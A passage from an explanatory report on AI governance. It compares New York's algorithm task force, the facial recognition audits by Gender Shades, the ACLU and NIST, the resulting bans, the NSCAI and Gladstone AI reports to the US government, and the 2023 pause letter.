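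City officials cited privacy and security as reasons for withholding information. These were real constraints, since some systems contain personal records and others belong to private suppliers. But Stoyanovich and Barocas replied that nobody could weigh such concerns without basic details of the systems. They asked the Council to give task force members a legal right to information if the city still refused. At the same hearing, the task force's chairs said they did not plan to list the systems in use.

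A week later AI Now published its own chart of known systems, drawn from press reports and public documents. After lawyers had worked out a review procedure, task force members eventually examined four systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

### The official report and the shadow report

The task force published its report in November 2019, after collecting more than 400 suggestions. It mainly recommended creating a central office, called an "Organizational Structure", to write guidelines, help agencies, take questions from the public and develop a method for assessing unequal effects. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report left those powers out. The task force also discussed systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, but chose not to single out any type of technology.

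Whittaker told WNYC (*New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses*, 2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". The report partly supports her claim, since it acknowledges that reaching consensus sometimes meant choosing a more general recommendation over a specific one.

AI Now released *Confronting Black Boxes* about two weeks after the official report. It is a *shadow report*, an independent report published to correct or complete an official one. Its contributors wrote it before they saw the official version, so it offers alternative recommendations and a history of the process rather than a line-by-line rebuttal.

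| Subject | Task force | Shadow report |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems to cover | A new office writes guidelines for setting priorities | A definition centred on decisions that affect human welfare, and a public archive that also lists excluded systems |
| Explanations | Guidelines for answering enquiries | A reply within 20 days, or five business days for critical matters such as benefits |
| Unequal effects | A new office develops ways to assess them | A suggested four-fifths threshold, with a public justification for using any system that fails it |
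| Proven harm | Officials meet to draw up an action plan | Stop using the system at once if a comparable manual process exists, otherwise redesign it with the people affected |

The shadow report set out deadlines and thresholds even though its contributors had no better access to the city's systems than the task force, so lack of information cannot be the only reason the official report was vague. The need for agreement between agencies and their critics mattered at least as much. However, the shadow report's contributors did not have to persuade an agency that it could answer every request in 20 days. Some task force members had argued that detailed rules risked "projecting more certainty than was reasonable", and neither group had seen enough systems to tell whether that was true.

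### The officer, the auditors and a second office

The mayor acted on the main recommendation the same day. New York City Office of the Mayor's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019) created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, "informed by" the task force's recommendations. The officer was to write policies for fair use, set up a procedure for investigating complaints and report on progress every two years from December 2020. This was fast for commissioned work, and the order's wording links it unusually clearly to the report. But the task force had recommended little that would inconvenience the city, and the officer reported to the same mayoral office that had chaired the task force. Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report, called the post an effort for the city "to seem like they did something", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms,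 Experts Warn* (2019).

In January 2022 the new mayor, Eric Adams, abolished the post after 26 months through New York City Office of the Mayor's *Executive Order No. 3* (2022) and gave its general duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation. He could do this by order because his predecessor had created the post that way. The Council then passed Local Law 35, which requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. Agencies were still reporting under it in 2026.

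Tom DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, audits the city from outside its government. In February 2023 his auditors reported on the years 2019 to 2022. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), they found that the city had set up a framework for reporting tools, but not the policies on fair use or the complaints mechanism that de Blasio had ordered. Agencies reported 23 tools in 2020, but the city published only 16. The education department failed to report software that used AI to write pupils' lesson plans. None of the four agencies examined had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its tools. The auditors thus had details of agencies' practice that the task force had struggled to get.

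The Adams administration published an action plan with 37 goals later that year and said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish how many it had completed (*New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, 2025). In November 2025 the Council tried again with three bills, the GUARD Act. They provided for an office, based on a law this time instead of a mayor's order, to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints. According to the New York City Council (2025), they also provided for citywide standards for fairness testing and a published list of the systems the office had assessed before use.

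The new office was due by June 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that by late summer the city had set aside six posts for it but announced nothing further. DiNapoli's auditors had meanwhile followed up on their 2023 recommendations and found all three only "partially implemented", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance and begun assessing risks, but some assessments were voluntary. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, nine years after the draft of Vacca's bill that would have required one.

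### Gender Shades and its follow-up

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They did not have to ask an agency for anything. The software they tested performs facial analysis, whereas the facial recognition that police use compares a face with other photographs to identify the person.

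The researchers first needed better test images, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two widely used collections had lighter skin. A system could fail badly on darker skin and still get a high average score. The researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Official portraits are mostly well lit and face the camera, which made them a fairly easy test. The researchers classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use, then combined the six types into a lighter and a darker group.

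In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They sent the companies the results before publishing them in February 2018. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, and published the results in January 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
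|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The figures are error rates. Lighter-skinned women had intermediate rates in 2017, for example 1.7% with Microsoft's system and 7.1% with IBM's.

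The follow-up comes close to showing what would have happened without the first test. All three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named released better systems within about a year, while Amazon and Kairos, which they had not named, still made errors on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse start. But when Microsoft announced its update, it said it was responding to concerns about accuracy on darker skin, so there is little doubt that the first test influenced its product.

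### Members of Congress and the arrest photographs

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, tested Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition. It built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and used the service to compare them with official portraits of all 535 members of Congress. In the test, which cost $12.33, the service wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested.

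Of the 28 false matches, 11 (about 39%) were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. If false matches were unrelated to race, 11 or more would be people of colour about 1.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the numbers are small. The ACLU was also a campaigner with a stake in the result. Two months earlier, it had asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

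Amazon objected to both sets of tests. Its main complaint about the ACLU's test was the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The ACLU had used 80%, and Amazon said it recommended 99% for police work. Amazon's staff ran their own test at 99% with a much larger set of faces and reported no false matches. They also pointed out that the ACLU had not published its data.

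The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting, and that nothing stopped police from leaving it there. In January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold. Amazon's objection was sound about how well the software could perform, but the ACLU had a better idea of how police were using it.

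Amazon disputed *Actionable Auditing*, arguing that guessing gender was a different task from identifying a person and that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version. Its own tests of a newer version, on more than 12,000 images, had found no significant difference between ethnic groups. Buolamwini answered that the errors mattered because Amazon sold the analysis product too, and that weakness in one task was a reason to check the other. Dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. None of this proved that recognition had the same bias as gender classification. Testing that properly required many companies' algorithms and millions of photographs of people whose identities were known.

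### The federal test

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, using photographs from other federal agencies. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images included police mugshots and photographs from visa applications and border crossings.

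NIST tested one-to-one matching, where software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Many algorithms produced false positives, matching two different people, 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Among algorithms developed in the US, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Several algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. In one-to-many searches, the kind police run against a database, African American women had the highest false positive rates. Differences in false negatives, where the software misses a true match, were much smaller.

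Industry groups stressed another of NIST's findings, that some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any difference between demographic groups in one-to-many searches. NIST also noted that *Gender Shades* and its follow-up had not tested recognition, although people often cited them as if they had. Its report therefore confirmed the suspicion behind the independent tests, but not their numbers. It also left the question about Rekognition unanswered, because Amazon had not submitted the software for testing.

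New York's police told state auditors that NIST had evaluated their facial recognition tool. But according to City & State, the auditors found no evidence that the police had read the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool should be.

### What lawmakers and companies cited

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. In the ordinance, the city argued that the danger to civil rights outweighed the benefits, and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and expose people to continuous monitoring. It did not rely on error rates, which was sensible for a permanent ban because an argument based on inaccuracy weakens whenever a company releases a more accurate version.

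Lawmakers elsewhere used the accuracy argument more openly. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned the technology in June 2019, and its council noted that the software was less accurate on women, young people and people of colour. Oakland, California, followed in July, and its council president gave inaccuracy, intrusiveness and the potential for abuse as reasons in a memo. All three cities acted before NIST published its results, so they could only have relied on independent work or more general objections.

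The closest link between a test and a vote comes from California. In August 2019, while the state legislature was considering a ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, the ACLU repeated its experiment on the 120 legislators. Rekognition wrongly matched 26 of them, including Phil Ting, the bill's author, who used the result to argue for the ban. The final law, signed in October, cited repeated misidentification of women, young people and people of colour. But the bill had passed one chamber before the test, so the test may have helped to get it adopted but did not put the idea on the agenda.

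Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020. The city's police commissioner, William Gross, had told councillors that he didn't want the technology until it was completely reliable, and that he, as an African American, could be misidentified too. His statement carries some weight because he was a police chief. By then, however, Boston had NIST's results as well as the independent ones, and George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer had brought protests to most American cities.

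The companies' announcements came in the same month. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. He cited mass surveillance and racial profiling and called for bias testing of AI used by police. Two days later, Amazon halted police use of Rekognition for one year and said it hoped Congress would pass rules in that time. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a national law grounded in human rights. None of the three named *Gender Shades* or the ACLU's test as its reason. Amazon had disputed the tests for nearly two years but halted police use within about two weeks of the start of the protests. The protests were clearly the immediate cause, though the tests help explain why facial recognition was among the first things the companies gave up.

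### Which bans and moratoria have lasted

The facial recognition bans in San Francisco, Oakland, Somerville, Boston and Portland, Oregon, probably still stand in 2026, as none had been repealed by 2025. Portland went further than the others in September 2020 by also forbidding private businesses to use the technology in places open to the public. Enforcement has been weaker than the laws' wording implies. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which also restricts the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

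Other restrictions have expired or been loosened. California's law against facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020, then let its police use the technology for violent crimes in 2022, when the city was worried about rising crime. Virginia also replaced its near-ban that year with a law allowing use under certain conditions.

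Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, and Microsoft kept its restriction and in 2024 applied a similar one to its Azure OpenAI service. IBM's withdrawal had limits, since in 2023 the company accepted a British government contract for a biometric platform that included facial matching. These pledges covered less of the police market than the companies' size might suggest, because specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI made no similar promise.

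### How far access explains the difference

Buolamwini, Gebru and the ACLU could test a facial recognition system because its maker sold it online to anyone. They chose the photographs, kept the results and published when they liked. The New York task force was studying systems that existed only inside agencies, and those agencies had seats on the task force. If the city had been required in 2018 to hand over a list of these systems and some test results, members could have spent that winter arguing about actual systems instead of spreadsheets.

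The outside testers also had limited access, and Amazon's objections focused on those limits. A customer can measure a product's errors but cannot see what threshold a police force uses, how good its photographs are or what an officer does after a match. The state auditors could ask the agencies about these practices. NIST could compare nearly 200 algorithms, but only those that developers chose to submit. No assessor had all three kinds of access, so none could answer all of these questions.

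The two efforts also required different things of government. A city council can ban a technology without building anything, but New York's task force had to design procedures for dozens of agencies, which then had to find the staff and money to run them. Bans were easiest where the police had the least to lose. San Francisco's police said they were not using facial recognition when the city banned it. New York's police had used it since 2011, and the city's lawmakers did not ban it, although they had access to the same test results as lawmakers elsewhere. Instead, in June 2020, they passed the POST Act, which requires the police to disclose the surveillance technology they use.

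## Two reports for the US government: the National Security Commission on AI and Gladstone AI

In 2018, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which had its own staff and budget and close ties to the lawmakers it advised. Congress had already written several of the commission's recommendations into law by the time the NSCAI published its final report in March 2021. In late 2022, the State Department commissioned a second assessment from Gladstone AI, a four-person company. Gladstone's report, published in March 2024, warned of catastrophic risks and proposed much stricter rules, but no US statute or executive order is known to cite it. The federal government paid for both assessments, so official sponsorship alone cannot explain why the NSCAI had so much more influence.

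### How Congress set up the commission

Congress created the NSCAI in the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2019 fiscal year, which President Trump signed in August 2018. Congress passes such an act every year to set defence policy, so the commission had a regular chance to get its proposals into law. The act required the commissioners to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the rest of the mandate, including investment, competition with other countries, the workforce, the risks of military use, and ethics. Congress had thus largely decided that it wanted more AI in defence, and the commission's job was mainly to work out how to get it.

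The people who would receive NSCAI's advice also chose most of its 15 commissioners. According to NSCAI, members of Congress nominated 12, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees each nominated one of the 12, so both parties had a share. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who became the commission's chair. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated the vice chair, former deputy defence secretary Robert Work.

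The commission's charter provided for about $5 million a year and a staff of 26. Congress originally wanted it to finish in October 2020, then gave it another year.

### Commissioners with business interests

Four commissioners worked for companies that compete for Pentagon cloud computing contracts: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Schmidt was still on the board of Google's parent company when the commission started work, and later invested in a defence contractor. WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) pointed out that some of the commission's recommendations would bring these companies business. One was for the Pentagon to build an AI platform using "a pool of vetted cloud companies", and another was for it to use commercial AI for its administrative work. Meredith Whittaker, who had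 sat on New York's task force, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body".

Criticism of Schmidt grew after the commission closed. A 2022 CNBC investigation, reposted by Newsio, linked him to more than 50 investments in AI companies during his time as chair. The first, about five months after his appointment, was in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. CNBC also reported, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that there was no indication he had broken any ethics rules.

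The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, told WIRED that most of the 15 members came from outside the technology industry and that lawmakers and government agencies had appointed them. Schmidt's spokesperson said Schmidt had filed the required ethics paperwork and Pentagon lawyers had reviewed it. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. These replies address whether the commissioners followed the rules, but not the critics' main objection, which was that the rules let someone advise Congress on AI spending while investing in AI companies.

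The recommendation may have been sound despite the conflict of interest. The Pentagon had little prospect of matching commercial cloud services on its own, and a commission without technology executives might have reached the same view. Such a commission would probably have been harder to accuse of self-interest, though, and might have paid more attention to limits on the technology. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, complained to WIRED that the commission had not proposed comprehensive privacy legislation or any concrete rights for people harmed by AI.

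### EPIC's lawsuit

According to EPIC, the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings during its first year, all closed to the public. In February and September 2019, EPIC asked for records and access to meetings, and it sued at the end of September.

The case concerned two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to hand over existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups of outside advisers to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers as they go along. In December 2019 the court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, because Congress had made it an independent establishment within the executive branch. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee.

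Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He found that a body could release old records on request and still publish new ones without being asked. The government also argued that the commissioners were technically federal employees, so the commission fell under an exemption for committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees. McFadden found that the commissioners were temporary and intermittent employees, because they had other jobs and met every other month in a temporary organisation. He ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

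The commission later held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and released over 2,500 pages of records. The commissioners cited these figures in their final report as evidence of a commitment to transparency, but a lawsuit had forced the commission to open its meetings. EPIC settled the case in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021).

The records included emails about a footnote attacking the EU's data protection law. They also included an internal report that described China's use of AI as "draconian" but called mass surveillance "a killer application" for the technology. The public learned that Schmidt's ethics disclosure ran to 38 pages, but not what was in it. The European Commission had likewise refused to release its own experts' conflict-of-interest declarations.

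EPIC had won the kind of legal right to information that two members of New York's task force had requested from the City Council, but it had much less effect on the commission's recommendations. EPIC had asked the commission to propose binding limits on the use of AI. The commissioners instead recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal restrictions, and they did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons.

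### Draft laws for busy legislators

The commission began advising Congress before its final report. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, from March 2020, included an appendix of legislative language in time for that year's defence act. The 756-page final report contained draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the president.

The commission's sponsors were also well placed to turn its recommendations into law. Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, had worked together to establish the commission, and by 2021 they led the House subcommittee responsible for defence technology. That March, Stefanik told a defence industry convention that they had put many of the recommendations into the previous year's act and would do the same with the final ones, MeriTalk reported. Langevin said much the same in a statement reproduced by Vote Smart. Both had reason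 to praise a body they had created, but their statements are fairly good evidence because they were describing their own part in drafting the law.

It is harder to say how many recommendations became law. The available figures come from different sources and count different things.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| The commission, quoted by WIRED | Its recommendations in the defence act for 2021 | 19 |
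| The commission's closing announcement | The same | "over 19" |
| Former spokesperson Tara Rigler | The same | 19 |
| Stanford summary of the act for 2022 | Provisions on AI and related technology | 14, of which 1 names the commission |
| Stanford summary of the act for 2023 | Provisions on AI and related technology | 14, of which 1 names the commission |

The first three figures all come from the commission or its former staff. Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, reported the closing announcement, and Rigler gave her figure to the AI newsletter The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The Batch also stated that the recommendations had entered "over 190 laws" that year, but the WIRED article it cited contains no such number, so the claim is best ignored. The figure of 19 is more plausible, but it does not show what share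 of the commission's proposals Congress accepted or how closely it followed their wording.

The outside summaries come from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which described each act's provisions but did not try to count the commission's successes. For the two later acts, the summaries give only a minimum number of adopted recommendations, since Congress can adopt a recommendation without naming its source. Nobody outside the commission seems to have produced a comparable total.

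Some individual claims are also weaker than the total suggests. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had notified Congress of its plan for the bureau in June 2019, a month before the commission's first report. The claim about the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's main AI office at the time, is stronger. The commission recommended that the center's director report directly to the deputy secretary of defence, and the 2021 act required this. The Pentagon had set up the center before the commission existed, so the commission influenced its standing but not its creation. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new office.

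The next year's defence act required the Department of Defense to respond to the report, a requirement few AI assessments have had. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the text. Every year for two years, the Secretary of Defense had to tell committees of Congress whether the department would carry out each recommendation that concerned it. The secretary had to give a timetable, a plan and any extra resources needed for those it accepted, and reasons for rejecting any others. The department also had to brief the same committees on its progress and spending.

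The act for 2023 contained a weaker version for civilian agencies. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*, the White House budget office had to "consider" the commission's recommendations when advising agencies on their use of AI. The office did not have to accept them or explain its decisions.

The commission's most ambitious spending proposal was to raise federal funding for non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 (Defense One, 2021). In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called for the same sum and credited the commission. This is clear evidence that the commission influenced the agenda, but three years after its proposal, federal spending was still far below that level.

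### A private successor

Four days after the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation to continue its work. Bajraktari became its chief executive and Work joined the board. *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) reported that Schmidt was backing the team behind the 756-page report. According to EPIC, the money came from a fund owned by Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

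The new body was modelled on a project that Nelson Rockefeller set up in 1956 under Henry Kissinger. That project's call for a military build-up after the launch of Sputnik is credited with shaping American strategy in the Cold War. By the definitions used here, the new body's reports are independent assessments, although many of the people who worked on the commission's reports also produce these. Its staff kept their contacts in Congress and the Pentagon but lost the commission's official mandate. They also no longer had to open their meetings or release their records. EPIC had spent two years in court to obtain the commission's records.

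### Gladstone AI's action plan

The State Department gave Gladstone a contract worth about $250,000, roughly a twentieth of the National Security Commission on AI's planned budget for one year. Gladstone says the department commissioned the work in October 2022, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* gives the date as November. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so on either date the department was asking about advanced AI before most of Washington was.

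The company's founders, the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. They spent 13 months on it and spoke to more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. Some of these conversations were informal, so employees could say things their employers might not have approved, but outsiders could not check what they said.

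*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) focused on two dangers: that someone might use advanced AI as a weapon, perhaps after stealing it from an American developer, and that developers might lose control of their own systems. Its five-part plan would have required action from different branches of government.

| Part of the plan | Main proposals | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
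| Interim safeguards | Compulsory safety measures for developers, a body to monitor AI, and controls on the supply of chips and other inputs | The executive branch, within one to three years |
| Preparedness | Training for officials, warning signs to watch for, and contingency plans | Federal agencies |
| Research | Money for safety research, and technical standards | Federal agencies, with funds from Congress |
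| Permanent regulation | An agency able to license AI development, criminal and civil liability, and emergency powers | Congress, in four years or more |
| International rules | A treaty regime, an agency to verify compliance, and joint supply controls | The United States and its allies |

The limits on computing power were based on the *breakout timeline*, the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a system as good as the best existing ones. Arms-control experts use the same term for the time a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear weapon. Regulators would decide how much warning the government needed, then restrict access to computing power and other inputs until a breakout took at least that long. Harris and colleagues gave the example of 18 months for a system equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

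A rough calculation shows how strict that would be. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, assuming it runs at 40% of its maximum speed. Around 1,100 of these chips could therefore complete that training in 18 months, not counting the time needed to obtain the chips and data. Many companies and universities could afford that number. The limit would also have to fall as better training methods reduced the computation required.

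Time magazine, which had the full report, described a stricter proposal under which Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The new agency might begin with a limit just above what GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had needed. According to Time, the report also recommended that the authorities consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, with possible prison sentences. A limit at that level, if never raised, would have outlawed several of the leading models released since. Harris and colleagues expected regulators to revise the thresholds and acknowledged that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and needed checking by specialists.

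A disclaimer on the first page stated that the contents were the authors' responsibility and did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Such disclaimers are routine in contracted research. They let authors make proposals that officials could not, but they also let the client pay for a report without taking a position on it.

### How Washington received the report

The report attracted a lot of press coverage when it was released on 11 March 2024, and even an insurance trade publication, Claims Journal (2024), quoted its plan for overlapping controls. Many headlines stressed that the State Department had commissioned it. A department official confirmed this to CNN but repeated that the report did not represent the government's views. The White House pointed to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023 and did not commit to any of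 the proposals.

Greg Allen, who led AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to ban training AI models above a computing threshold. He noted that existing policy used such thresholds to decide which developers had to report on their work. He thought it would take some kind of outside shock to change that.

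On the same day, Beall, who had by then left Gladstone, launched Americans for AI Safety, a political committee that could raise unlimited sums to spend on elections. It aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Perhaps Beall doubted that the State Department would get the proposals adopted without outside pressure. The launch made the report easier to dismiss as campaigning, even though the research had started well before the committee existed. Congress passed no such law that year. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risks, but the governor vetoed it.

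No federal law or executive order is known to cite Gladstone's report, but officials could still have used it in private briefings or internal memos, and a mention in a committee paper would be easy to miss. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Gladstone was talking to officials while they were writing the order, but it came out four months before Gladstone finished the report, and many others had proposed computing thresholds. On the public evidence, the report drew some attention to the subject for a few weeks and had no demonstrable effect on any rule.

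### The federal measures of June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government took two steps that look a little like Gladstone's plan. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government had created one in practice.

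Gladstone had proposed export controls and licensing two years earlier, but that does not show it influenced these measures, because each idea has an older source. The United States imposed broad controls on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, the month Gladstone says its contract began, and the NSCAI had recommended controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute test their models before release.

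The measures also differ from Gladstone's plan. Gladstone wanted supply chain controls to slow the spread of advanced AI, followed by a regulator established by law. The Commerce Department applied existing powers to two finished models from one company, and the testing framework was officially voluntary. No better evidence of the report's influence has come to light, such as a distinctive detail like the 18-month breakout timeline or a statement by an official who had used the report. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was withholding information about the framework, so outsiders could not properly compare its text with the report's.

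### Why Congress acted on one report

The most important difference was probably the client. The NSCAI advised the committees that write the annual defence act, and some of the lawmakers who had created it or chosen its members could put its proposals into the next draft. The defence act for 2021 is named after Thornberry, who had nominated Schmidt. Gladstone's client, the State Department, handles foreign policy. It could negotiate with allies, but it could not create a regulator, make developers liable for harm or order other agencies to prepare for an AI emergency.

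The commission's advice was easier to use because it came with draft legislation, which congressional aides could copy from the appendix. Gladstone's plan mostly described what new laws should achieve and left the drafting to others. Even draft legislation needs a legislator to sponsor it, though. European campaigners also drafted amendments to the AI Act, and these had an effect only because members of the European Parliament were willing to propose them.

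The commissioners' standing also helped. They included a former deputy defence secretary and the heads of large companies, and Schmidt warned the House Armed Services Committee in person, about a week before the final report, that Chinese leadership in technology was "a national crisis". The Harris brothers had briefed officials too, but few members of Congress would have recognised their names. However, the commissioners' standing also led to the accusations about conflicts of interest at the NSCAI.

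The commission's legal mandate gave it three years, so it could submit proposals for more than one defence act. Congress later required the Pentagon to respond to its recommendations. Gladstone wrote its report under a contract, and no rule required the State Department to respond publicly. The drawback of the commission's mandate was that it exposed the commission to EPIC's lawsuit.

All four differences favoured the NSCAI, but so did the content of its advice. It mostly asked Congress to spend money, train people and give AI offices more authority, which few powerful interests opposed. Gladstone wanted to restrict some of the country's most valuable companies. The fate of the commission's own proposals suggests that this mattered. In late 2021 Congress was considering two of its safeguards for the next defence act: a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security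 agency and armed service, and formal assessments of AI systems' risks to privacy and civil liberties. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) lists neither among the provisions that passed, though it lists easier contracting with AI companies and training for military leaders. A year later Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to write policies that took privacy and civil rights into account, a narrower measure than the commission had wanted. The same commission, with the same sponsors in Congress, had more difficulty when it asked for limits. Gladstone's proposals would probably have gone further with a mandate like the NSCAI's, but a ban on large training runs would still have been very hard to pass.

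## Open letters from 2023 to 2026

People who sign an open letter have even less standing with a government than Gladstone AI had. No official or committee has asked for their views or a draft bill, but they can demand whatever they like and publish at any time. Scientists and campaigners asked for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a much milder letter with their employers' approval.

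### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter also asked governments for longer-term measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

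The institute is an American non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Most of its money came from a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Elon Musk, an earlier donor, was the letter's best-known signatory and had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the month it was published. The letter was independent of government, but some of its backers had a commercial stake in AI.

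The institute dated the letter 22 March and released it about a week later. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The institute's total eventually reached 31,810. A figure of 50,000 that also circulated in 2023 may have included signatures the institute had not yet checked.

For a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that almost none of the respondents had much hope, when they signed, that companies would pause for six months. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and some thought the letter would give companies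 an excuse to be cautious. Most did not share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter, and they spoke about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power as well as losing control of AI.

The sample was small, and people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. But the answers make the letter's influence harder to judge. It failed completely in its main demand, because the companies carried on, but it did rather well at achieving what these signatories said they wanted. It also gave officials a poor guide to what experts recommended, since many of the experts who signed it would have recommended something else.

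### What officials did with the letter

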